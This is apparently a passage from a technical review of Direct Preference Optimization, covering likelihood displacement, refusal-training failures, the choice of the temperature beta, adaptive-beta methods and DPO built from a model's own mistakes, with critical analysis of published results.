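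Yan and colleagues demonstrate the drop more convincingly than they explain it. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability, and find that the gradient for the rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, while the gradient for the chosen one vanishes. But with respect to the log-likelihoods, the two gradients always have the same size, βσ(−βΔ), and both shrink as the margin grows. The gradient for the rejected response grows without limit because it is divided by a probability close to zero. Training adjusts the model's weights, and the chain rule multiplies by that probability again, which cancels the division. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues find that the gradients for individual tokens are on a similar scale. They also argue that reward models avoid the imbalance, but they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect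 to rewards, and DPO's gradients are equally balanced with respect to its implicit rewards. Any real difference between the two must come from the way a policy's probabilities depend on one another.

### Training to refuse

The most worrying example comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models that already refused many unsafe requests refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

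DPO lowered the refusal rate, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT, with similar falls on test prompts. More than 70% of the prompts had produced two refusals, so most of the training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much like "Never" and "No". The refusal rate also dropped when the researchers trained only on the pairs with two refusals, and when they trained only on the pairs with two non-refusals.

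The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result, because none of the preference pairs rewarded helpfulness. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, and infer that displacement may often be harmless there. In those settings, a response similar to the chosen one is usually acceptable too, whereas here the probability moved from refusing to complying.

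### Falls that accompany improvement

Rafailov and colleagues argue that we should expect some fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on these responses before DPO, so the responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over such samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model.

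In the two-response example from the first section, the probabilities move from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. The average change in log-probability is −0.51, even if the response that became more likely is much better than the other.

Rafailov and colleagues compared this average with win rates on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. As the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, the win rate rose at first, then declined. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even required for improvement under the standard procedure.

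The argument applies to an average over responses like the reference model's own. It doesn't justify a fall from 0.85 to 0.01 in the probability of the token that the model should produce. It also applies poorly when the chosen responses come from elsewhere, which may explain a pattern in Yan and colleagues' results. They trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems, taking each response either from the model itself or from an outside source. They measured the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave full marks, averaged over two benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 44.5%.

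| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen, log-probability per token | Rejected, log-probability per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Model | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 44.2% |
| Model | Weaker model | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Weaker model | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 46.6% |

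The chosen responses became less likely only in the first row, which has the best score. The 13-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, and its score rose from 32.2% to 37.1%. The dataset's solutions started much less likely, so they had more room to rise. Yan and colleagues stress instead that the rejected likelihood fell most slowly in the first row. Either way, a developer who judged the runs only by the chosen likelihood would have picked the wrong one.

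### Keeping the chosen response likely

The most direct remedy adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

−log σ(βΔ) − γ log π_θ(y_w | x)

The chosen response then becomes more likely whenever

g_w · g_l < (1 + γ / (βσ(−βΔ))) ‖g_w‖²

In the second row of the gradient table, the overlap is 1.25 times ‖g_w‖². With β = 0.1, any γ above 0.0125 therefore reverses the fall at the start of training. As the margin grows, the error weight shrinks and the added term dominates the gradient, so late training increasingly resembles supervised fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between limiting displacement and learning from preferences.

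Other methods act only when the chosen response has fallen below its likelihood under the reference model. Pal and colleagues' version, DPO-Positive or DPOP, subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid. As Yuan and colleagues write it, the loss is

−log σ(βΔ − λ max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_w | x)))

When both responses in the worked pair fall by 10 or more nats, λ = 0.1 raises the loss from 0.403 to 0.854, above its starting value. The other two outcomes with the same margin keep their loss of 0.403, because the chosen response's log-likelihood has not fallen below −45. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, use the same trigger to switch on a separate likelihood term, because their training pairs include correct steps and near-copies with injected errors.

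Filtering removes the troublesome pairs before training. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. A smaller dataset also means less training, which could explain why refusals didn't drop but not why they increased. However, the filter discards at least 85% of the data.

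Ren and Sutherland suggest fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push them down, so there is less squeezing. Before DPO, a model trained this way was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

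More recent proposals change the optimiser or the penalty. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply and counters it with an optimiser that favours flatter regions. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence with other measures of how much two distributions differ.

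### Whether β changes the displacement

In the equations for a single step, β appears only in the common factor C, so it changes how far the two likelihoods move but not whether they rise or fall. At the first step this holds for a whole batch, because every pair starts with the same weight. Two runs that start from the same model and batch therefore take their first step in the same direction, whatever their values of β.

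Later in training, β can matter because it changes the relative weight of the pairs and how far the policy moves from the reference model. A smaller β usually allows larger margins, which gives overlapping gradients more opportunity to lower the chosen response's likelihood. This is plausible but conjectural, with some indirect support. Rafailov and colleagues trained with seven values of β and found that the final KL divergence clearly depended on it. If the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own, their average likelihood should fall further as the policy moves away from that model.

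In Kruzhilov's sweep of β, the policy trained with plain gradient descent moved furthest at an intermediate value, which complicates the prediction. Displacement may peak there too, but Kruzhilov measured margins and KL divergence, not the likelihood of the chosen responses. How far the policy moves also does not show whether the shift is benign or catastrophic.

The case for using two temperatures is clearer. Yan and colleagues multiply the chosen response's log-ratio by β⁺ and the rejected one's by β⁻. In the second row of the gradient table, β⁺ = 0.1 and β⁻ = 0.08 would leave the chosen response's likelihood unchanged, since 0.1 × 4 equals 0.08 × 5. With these values, the share of full marks rose from 29.9% to 30.1% on one mathematics benchmark and from 80.2% to 81.2% on another, compared with ordinary DPO. On a poetry task, quality peaked at about β⁻ = 0.08 and declined below it. These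 results measure quality, so they do not show that the likelihoods moved as intended. With two temperatures, the loss no longer depends only on the margin, which breaks its link to the KL-penalised objective.

β also affects how strongly the remedies work. If a developer lowers β from 0.1 to 0.01 and leaves γ at 0.0125, the multiplier on ‖g_w‖² at the start of training rises from 1.25 to 3.5. The chosen response may then hold up better at the smaller β only because the added likelihood term has become relatively stronger. A fair test of β would have to scale γ with it.

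## How output quality varies with the temperature

Researchers have studied how β affects a model's answers by training models with several values of β and having a judge compare their outputs. Much of the later work on adjusting β builds on experiments from 2023 and 2024, which used models that are small by current standards.

### Film reviews, 2023

The developers of DPO ran the first sweep of the temperature, β, in 2023, on film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to continue reviews from openings of two to eight tokens, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used a sentiment classifier to label the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs. They trained with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 steps they measured the average sentiment score of the policy's outputs and its KL divergence from the reference model, and plotted one against the other. For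 comparison, they ran PPO with target divergences from 3 to 12 nats. DPO scored higher than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward.

The plot is good evidence about DPO and PPO, but it doesn't show which β is best. Each run contributed points from many stages of training, so a given divergence could come from a small β early in a run or a larger β later. The plot was also unlikely to reveal overoptimisation, because the same classifier labelled the training pairs and graded the outputs. A repetitive review would still have scored well if the classifier found it positive.

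DPO's developers used β = 0.5 for summaries and β = 0.1 for dialogue, with almost no tuning. The dialogue model's win rate fell slightly late in training, and they asked whether this was overoptimisation.

### A hump in the win rate, 2024

In a 2024 study of overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They covered 63 combinations of three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset.

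With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost at once. The 6.9B model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated, as one might expect given that IPO's loss has a finite target. Gemma 2 2B showed the same rise and fall on Anthropic's dialogue data with both DPO and SLiC.

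With 256 posts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points. The sweep can therefore show a hump shared by many runs, but it can't reliably rank neighbouring values of β.

In the runs with the smallest β, and so the weakest constraint, the win rate peaked after only a quarter of the data. This was roughly step 180 of about 720, 30 steps after the learning rate had finished warming up. The win rate then fell while the divergence kept growing. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so the decline can't be explained by repeated passes over the same pairs, the usual cause of overfitting.

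The early peak also means that the best β depends on when training stops. A β that is too small for a full epoch of training may work well if training stops after a quarter of one. The study used a single learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a lower one would probably have made the best β smaller for the same reason.

For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs with a positive margin was clearly related to the win rate, so a developer has to generate text and judge it to find the temperature with the highest win rate.

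Response length does not seem to explain the rise and fall in win rate, although DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for long answers in its training data. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8B runs, the win rate still rose and fell, perhaps even more sharply, and at small divergences the penalised models did worse than the ordinary ones. A large β does not prevent verbosity either. When the researchers regressed the log-likelihood ratio on response length, length explained more of the variation in small models and in those tightly constrained by a large β. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference model, learns the simplest features in the data.

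They also offer a reason why a small β should be riskier. It treats a partial response as having a value, which depends on the values of its possible continuations. Suppose two continuations are equally likely under the reference model and are worth 1 and 0. The value of the text so far is then

β log(0.5 e^(1/β) + 0.5)

which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. As β shrinks, the value approaches that of the best continuation. If the training data never covered that continuation and its value of 1 is a mistake, a small β passes nearly the whole mistake back to the earlier tokens. This is an interpretation and not a tested result. In the toy network that they trained on a single preference, probability leaked to unseen sequences in much the same way at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

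### The curve in the square root of the divergence

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier work on reward models. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement over the starting model is

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the temperature.) The derivative, a − b − b log d, is zero at d* = exp(a/b − 1), which is where the curve peaks. Writing R* for the improvement at the peak and u for d/d*, the formula becomes

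R = R* u(1 − log u)

At a quarter of the best divergence, u is 0.5 and the improvement is 85% of its peak. At four times the best divergence, u is 2 and the improvement is 61% of its peak. At 7.4 times, the improvement is zero. If the formula holds, undershooting the best divergence loses less of the improvement than overshooting it by the same factor, which is a reason to err towards a larger β.

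The formula's typical error was half that of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. A parabola in d that starts from zero and peaks in the same place as the formula gives 75% of the peak improvement at a quarter of the best divergence and no improvement at four times the best divergence. The data therefore support using the square root and a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't specifically support the formula's logarithm. It also remains uncertain how much quality is lost when the divergence exceeds its best value.

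Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain where the square root could come from. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. They prove that a policy with divergence K can't raise the average reward by more than K/t + t/2, for any positive number t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K).

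The amount of preference data also limits the improvement. A dataset of n comparisons contains at most 2n responses, and no method can do better than finding the best of these that suits the prompt. This caps the improvement at √(2 log(1 + 2pn)), where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Once the divergence exceeds log(1 + 2pn), the data can't support any further gain. Ten times as much data raises that threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

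To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues labelled up to 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They then used the small models to choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best true improvement grew roughly as √(log n), with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, although log n fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

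These experiments involved no DPO training, and the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but a language model generalises from one response to others. If the theory is taken literally with p = 1, the 36,000 training pairs of HelpSteer3 would justify a divergence of about 11 nats per response. At the peak of Kruzhilov's sweep on that dataset, the policy diverges by one nat per token and would exceed this limit within 12 tokens. The bound also levels off where measured win rates fall, so it explains why further divergence stops helping but not why it does harm.

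### Close pairs and wide pairs

The best β also seems to depend on the preference pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, took closely matched pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, since the same model wrote both responses. They made widely separated pairs by replacing the rejected responses with text from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B. They trained Pythia models of three sizes for one epoch and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the dataset's chosen responses. For the 1.4B model on closely matched pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. On widely separated pairs, a larger β tended to help.

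One explanation is that close pairs are more informative, so the model benefits from the larger changes that a small β allows, while wide pairs are easy to tell apart and a small β lets the model overfit them.

The target margin gives some support for using a larger β for wide pairs, where the difference in reward is larger, but this makes sense only if something goes wrong as margins grow, for example because every label agrees and the target is infinite. If 60% of raters would prefer the chosen response in a close pair and 95% would in a wide pair, the targets are 0.41/β and 2.94/β. Giving both pairs a margin of 10 would require a β of 0.04 for the close pair and 0.29 for the wide one. However, the margins don't need to be equal under the penalised objective. The wide pair should have a larger margin because its difference in reward is larger, and a single β is correct for both.

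The experiment changed the source of the responses as well as the gap in quality. In the wide set, a Pythia model wrote every rejected response, and the models in training were also Pythia models. Training could therefore lower the loss by separating responses by source rather than by quality, which would reduce the probability of text much like the policy's own. That probability must move to other responses, possibly worse ones, and a small β lets this process go further. This could produce the same pattern even if the gap in quality had no effect. A cleaner test would keep the sources fixed and vary only the quality.

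Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the explanation. When Wu and colleagues removed a fifth of the pairs from each batch, removing those with the largest gradients worked best. They describe these pairs as having the smallest gaps and being especially prone to flipped labels. If pairs with small gaps contain the most wrong labels, it isn't obvious that they should have the smallest β.

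### A new β for each batch

The method that Wu and colleagues propose, β-DPO, recalculates the temperature for every batch:

β_batch = β₀[1 + k(m̄ − m₀)]

Here β₀ is a base value, normally 0.1, and k is a scaling constant. m̄ is the batch's average of β₀Δ, and m₀ is the running average of m̄ across batches. A batch with larger margins than usual gets a larger β. The method also drops a fifth of the pairs in each batch, and pairs whose β₀Δ is far from m₀ are more likely to be dropped.

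The table gives win rates on Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| Batch-level β only | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Batch-level β and filtering | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

The paper's figure of more than 10% for the full method's gains is relative to the baseline, and the gains are between 4 and 6 percentage points. For the smallest model, most of the gain came from filtering, which reached 29.0% without any change to β. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 40.4% to 43.4% and that of a Mistral 7B model from 21.0% to 23.6%, although the Mistral model's raw win rate fell by about a point.

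Giving each pair its own β by the same formula worked worse than using a fixed or batch-level β. In a mixture with 10% wide pairs, the scores were 49.2% with per-pair β, 50.2% with fixed β and 57.7% with batch-level β. With 40% wide pairs, they were 16.8%, 29.2% and 34.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, which receive extreme values of β, and found that β₀Δ became more spread out under per-pair values.

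The formula suggests how this could happen. If k = 0.6 and m₀ = 0.5, a pair whose margin has fallen to −20 has a β₀Δ of −2 and a β of 0.1 × (1 − 1.5), or −0.05. With a negative β, the loss falls as the margin becomes more negative, so training pushes the pair further in the wrong direction and lowers its β again. With these values, about a fifth of the pairs would get a negative β if β₀Δ follows a bell curve around m₀ with a standard deviation of 2, unless the code imposes a lower limit. Averaging β over a batch of 64 pairs cuts its standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.015, which makes negative values very unlikely.

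But the same averaging means the rule changes β only slightly. In this example, β stays between 0.085 and 0.115 for about two-thirds of the batches. The rule also measures the gap in quality between responses by the policy's own margins, which are all zero at the start and grow as training succeeds. A high average may therefore show only that the model has already learned the pairs in the batch, whatever their gap in quality. Without a control that varies β at random by the same amount, it is hard to know why such small changes should help.

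The per-pair version still performed poorly when a separate reward model measured the gap. With one such model, per-pair values lowered the length-controlled win rate of a SimPO-trained Llama 3 8B from 53.7% to 49.1%, while batch-level values raised it to 54.9%.

### A β from the meaning of each pair

He and colleagues did include a random control when they tested SP²DPO, their method of setting each pair's β from language models' judgements before training begins. The scores for the size of the difference and for confidence in the label both run from 0 to 1, and the temperature is

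β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

so a size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 give β = 0.138. In the standard version, three language models each score the pair with three different prompts. The method takes the median over the prompts for each model and averages the resulting temperatures over the models. The annotators also say whether the difference concerns safety, factuality, style or something else, but this category does not enter the formula. A factual error and a lapse of style with the same scores therefore get the same β.

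SP²DPO (He et al.) and β-DPO (Wu et al.) both raise β when the gap between the two responses in a pair is wider, but for opposite reasons. SP²DPO is meant to make clear errors change the model more, while β-DPO is meant to make easy pairs change it less. A large β can have both effects, at different stages of training.

The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

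| | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.81 | 38.96 | 13.68 | 30.65 |
| Random β for each pair | 6.02 | 39.35 | – | 32.02 |
| SP²DPO, standard version | 6.82 | 41.02 | – | 34.19 |
| DPO, best of three fixed β | 7.45 | 41.08 | 32.57 | 34.80 |
| SP²DPO, best version | 7.55 | 42.15 | 31.23 | 34.19 |

The standard version did slightly worse than DPO with a fixed β on all three models that have a result. The best version beat DPO on two models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. But He and colleagues chose it from at least nine versions per model, compared with three attempts for DPO, and they used the same benchmark that supplies the final scores. Leads this small could easily come from the extra attempts.

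The standard version beat random temperatures by 0.8 to 2.2 points, which suggests that the annotations carry some useful information. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the random values averaged about 0.165 and the annotated ones may have had a different average. Shuffling the annotated values among the pairs would have kept the same average and tested only whether it matters which pair gets which value.

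SP²DPO is attractive in practice because it avoids a search over β for each new model. Using three annotators and three prompts requires about 540,000 calls to language models, but developers can reuse the resulting temperatures.

### Control by entropy and divergence

DualLoop-DPO adjusts β while the model trains, using two signals. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, sets the temperature for a batch to

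β = β_base(1 + 4H)

where H is the batch's entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The base value starts at 0.1 and changes slowly. At each step, the method multiplies it by

exp(0.01 × (KL − 0.04) / 0.04)

where KL is a smoothed measurement of the divergence and 0.04 is the target. If the divergence were twice the target throughout a run of 120 steps, the base value would grow by about 1% per step and end at 0.33. The method makes no adjustment when the divergence is within 10% of the target, and it keeps the base value between 0.05 and 2.

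Chai trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for 120 steps on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs, with one random seed. Two language models judged the outputs on 200 prompts, and together they preferred the adaptive model to one trained with a fixed β of 0.2 in 86% of comparisons. This fell to 80% without the entropy term and to 78% without the smoothing.

The adaptive model's 86% win rate over the fixed-β model is very high for a change to β alone, and it doesn't fit well with the other results. In an earlier test on 50 prompts, two judges preferred the fixed-β model to the untrained one 92% and 84% of the time, an average of 88%. If win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, the adaptive model should therefore beat the untrained one about 98% of the time. The measured figure was 87%, which would be expected if fixed-β training had made almost no difference.

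One judge preferred DualLoop-DPO to β-DPO in 91% of comparisons, and the other did in 64%. On safety prompts from Anthropic's dataset, the judges preferred the adaptive model to the untrained one only 30.5% of the time.

### Weights from a reward model

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, returns to the idea that close and wide pairs need different treatment, and objects that β-DPO's linear rule can produce negative temperatures. The proposed method, MADPO, leaves β fixed and changes the weight of each pair. It first trains a reward model on the preference data. If h is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the pair's loss is multiplied by

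σ(ch) / σ(h)

The number c is above 1 when the scores are close, below 1 when they are far apart, and exactly 1 at a threshold set by the developer. If a label contradicts the reward model by more than the threshold, the weight is 1.

For close pairs with many labels, this weighting has the same effect on the optimum as changing β. If raters agree with the reward model's probabilities, a share σ(h) of the labels favours one response and σ(−h) favours the other. The weighting changes these shares to σ(ch) and σ(−ch), which still add up to one, so the loss is lowest where βΔ = ch. A temperature of β/c would give the same target for Δ without the weighting. With c = 4 and β = 0.1, a close pair gets the target it would have at β = 0.025.

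With one label per pair, the weights mainly adjust for how reliable each label seems. If c = 3 and the two scores differ by 1, a label that agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.30, and one that contradicts it gets 0.18. When the label and the reward model agree, the weight is always between 0.5 and 2, because both sigmoids are between 0.5 and 1. The paper says that setting c near zero makes the model almost ignore obvious preferences, but this setting can at most halve their weight. The largest changes fall on labels that contradict the reward model, so much of MADPO's success may come from discounting doubtful labels.

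The experiments are consistent with this reading. Rho trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash judged the outputs for 1,000 posts twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Each score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Against the untrained model, DPO scored 42 to 45 points, depending on the sampling temperature. A version of MADPO that changed only the wide pairs scored 48 to 52, while one that changed only the close pairs, where most of the discounting happens, scored 80 to 83.

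In direct comparisons, the full method had a net win rate of 31 to 35 points over DPO, 65 to 68 over IPO, and 2 to 11 over β-DPO. The standard error of these figures is up to about 3 points, so the smallest leads over β-DPO could be noise. Rho tested only one model family and one task, and cautions against assuming that the gains carry over to others.

### How well the baselines were tuned

An adaptive method can look better than a fixed β only because the fixed value was poorly chosen. The table shows how β was chosen for the DPO baseline in each main comparison.

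| Method | Fixed β tried for DPO | Learning rate | Result against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both | +4 to +6 points in win rate |
| SP²DPO, best version | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | Same schedule for both | −1.3 to +1.1 points in win rate |
| DualLoop-DPO | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ for both | Preferred in 86% of comparisons |
| MADPO | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both | +31 to +35 points in net win rate |

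Wu and colleagues tried nine values of k and five filtering rates for β-DPO, but kept the DPO baseline at β = 0.1 in the main results. Small values of β had worked best in their sweep on the same dialogue data, so a fixed value below 0.1 might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

In the DualLoop-DPO experiment, the best fixed temperature was 0.2, the largest that Chai tried, so a larger one may have done better. The adaptive method could go well above 0.2. With an entropy of 0.5, its temperature would be 0.3 from the first step. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a higher average temperature, which a developer could get without any feedback.

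He and colleagues tuned DPO's β for each model, but the lowest value they tried was 0.1, whereas SP²DPO could use values down to 0.03. In *GAW-PO*, DPO had performed best with β near 0.02. A wider grid could only have helped DPO, and might have narrowed SP²DPO's already small lead.

Rho made the fairest comparison, tuning β for every method on separate validation data. But the search went no higher than 0.1, while the original DPO experiments used 0.5 for Reddit summaries. A better β is unlikely to erase the large lead over DPO, but nobody has measured how much would remain.

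The shared learning rates are a further weakness. Under AdamW, the learning rate largely determines how fast the policy moves at first, whatever the value of β. If the shared rate is too high for ordinary DPO, a method that raises β during training will appear to help because it slows the policy, but a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have worked as well. The early peaks in the 2024 sweep suggest that this may have happened. Ruling it out would require searching over β and the learning rate together, with several checkpoints per run and more than one random seed.

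## Using DPO to correct a fine-tuned model's own mistakes

Most pairs in the previous section compared general answers, and few concerned a particular error. When a task has known answers, a developer can build pairs from the errors the model still makes.

### Building pairs from wrong outputs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on correct examples of the task and save the checkpoint.
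2. Run that checkpoint several times on each labelled task, with some randomness, and mark each output right or wrong.
3. For each task with both kinds of output, pair a right one (chosen) with a wrong one (rejected).
4. Train with DPO from the same checkpoint, with a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "mistake-oriented DPO". They sample from the model on the same tasks they used for supervised fine-tuning, because a model can still get a task wrong after training on it.

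The sampling step is most likely to produce both a right and a wrong output on tasks the model gets right about half the time. If the model answers a task correctly with probability p, five samples include both with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. That is 94% when p is 0.5 but only 23% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. If the model gets a task wrong every time, none of its outputs can serve as the chosen response, so the developer has to get one from a person or another model.

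Drawing more samples brings in more of these extreme tasks, but that may not help. When Xu and colleagues drew more samples for mathematics problems, more of the problems produced pairs, but the trained models became less accurate.

### Why the pairs should come from the current model

DPO lowers the likelihood of the rejected response in each pair. If the current model no longer makes an error, making that error even less likely does little to improve its outputs.

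When the model wrote both responses in a pair, they also start with nearly equal log-probabilities. In the mathematics data of Yan and colleagues, the model gave its own solutions a log-probability of about −0.36 per token, whether right or wrong, and the dataset's solutions −1.43. For 100-token solutions, the model therefore starts out favouring its own wrong solution over the dataset's by about 108 nats, and DPO has to add a margin of that size to reverse the preference. The target margin for a 90% majority at β = 0.1 is only 22 nats.

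In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to classify social media posts. One version wrote a short rationale before its label, and the other gave only the label. The researchers then applied DPO to both with pairs that contained rationales, which did not match the label-only version's output format. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages them over the two classes, rose from 0.771 to 0.789 for the version that wrote rationales and fell from 0.781 to 0.699 for the label-only version.

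Even a model's own preference pairs go out of date as it trains. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports an experiment in which researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI laboratory, trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. Accuracy on the Math500 benchmark rose from 47.4% to 53.7% when the starting model generated all the pairs before training. It reached 58.7% with new pairs at every step, and 58.9% when the model generating the pairs was up to 100 steps behind the one being trained, so refreshing the pairs occasionally may be enough.

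Training on old pairs can also improve a model very little. *StalePO* (2026) trains translation models on legacy post-edits, which are people's past corrections of machine translations. Without an added term to anchor the model's existing behaviour, every quality score stayed near its level before this training. The experiment did not include fresh pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the age of the old ones.

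Pairs written by other models do work for broader goals. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts the practice around the Tülu 3 models in 2024, which required some responses from the model being trained, with the later theory of delta learning. This theory holds that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. SmolLM3 fits the theory, since its developers took many of its pairs from a large and a small Qwen model. But the contrast between a very strong and a very weak model covers many errors at once, including some that the model being trained no longer makes.

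### Video moderation

Lu and colleagues built a moderation system for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on 24,562 videos. For each video, the model analyses frames, text and, if necessary, user comments, then approves the video or assigns one of 15 violation categories. The team built DPO pairs from the model's right and wrong outputs on the same videos, and added pairs in which people had corrected a faulty analysis.

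The test set had 422 harmful and 578 acceptable videos. The paper's recall figures imply these counts:

| | Harmful videos missed | Acceptable videos flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 81 | 45 | 87.4% |
| With DPO | 65 | 11 | 92.4% |

DPO removed 50 of the 126 errors, and 34 of those 50 were false alarms. This is the clearest success among the three main cases here, but the comparison did not include extra supervised training or preference pairs from another source. The result therefore supports adding a DPO stage but can't show that the model's own mistakes were the best training data for it. The ablation also did not vary β.

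After deployment, the team repeated the procedure to keep up with new trends. They looked for videos where the model's verdict conflicted with user feedback, had people review them, and paired the corrected analyses with the model's wrong ones. A few hundred examples were enough for a daily update. When users disliked a video that broke no rule, a larger model wrote an explanation of why it was acceptable, so that the moderation model would not learn to ban videos just because users complained.

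### Polarisation detection at SemEval-2026

Gupta and colleagues entered a shared task in which systems decide whether an English social media post is polarised. Their fine-tuned model missed many polarised posts, and they wanted DPO to reduce these misses even if that meant some false alarms. On 160 development posts, misses fell from 29 to 13 but false alarms rose from 6 to 19, so total errors fell only from 35 to 32.

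To discourage misses, they ranked correct outputs above false alarms and false alarms above misses. Ranking false alarms above misses can't affect any pair, because the same post can't produce both. Every wrong output for a polarised post is a miss, and every wrong output for another post is a false alarm. The number of pairs from each kind of post can shift the balance between misses and false alarms.

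After the competition, they varied the number of pairs and tested on 1,452 posts:

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 158 | 137 | 295 | 0.7795 |
| DPO, 330 filtered pairs | 132 | 155 | 287 | 0.7889 |
| DPO, 721 pairs | 64 | 274 | 338 | 0.7637 |

Gupta and colleagues blame the larger set's lower score on noise in the data. The model also seems to have become more likely to answer "polarised" in general. It gave that label to 512 posts before DPO and to 743 after training on all 721 pairs, but the label was correct for only 533 posts.

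They then switched to Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and built preference pairs for the training posts it had got wrong. A second language model filtered these down to 299 pairs, 62% of which corrected false alarms. The paper is inconsistent about whether the fine-tuned Mistral model or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses, so the rejected ones may not be Mistral-Nemo's own mistakes.

They trained on these pairs for two epochs at each of nine values of β. The table also includes error counts calculated from the published accuracy and recall, and the macro-F1 calculated from those counts.

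| β | Macro-F1, published | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Macro-F1, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.8097 | 92 | 172 | 264 | 0.8097 |
| 0.10 | 0.8127 | 106 | 151 | 257 | 0.8127 |
| 0.15 | 0.8125 | 107 | 150 | 257 | 0.8125 |
| 0.20 | 0.8136 | 104 | 152 | 256 | 0.8136 |
| 0.25 | 0.8108 | 105 | 155 | 260 | 0.8108 |
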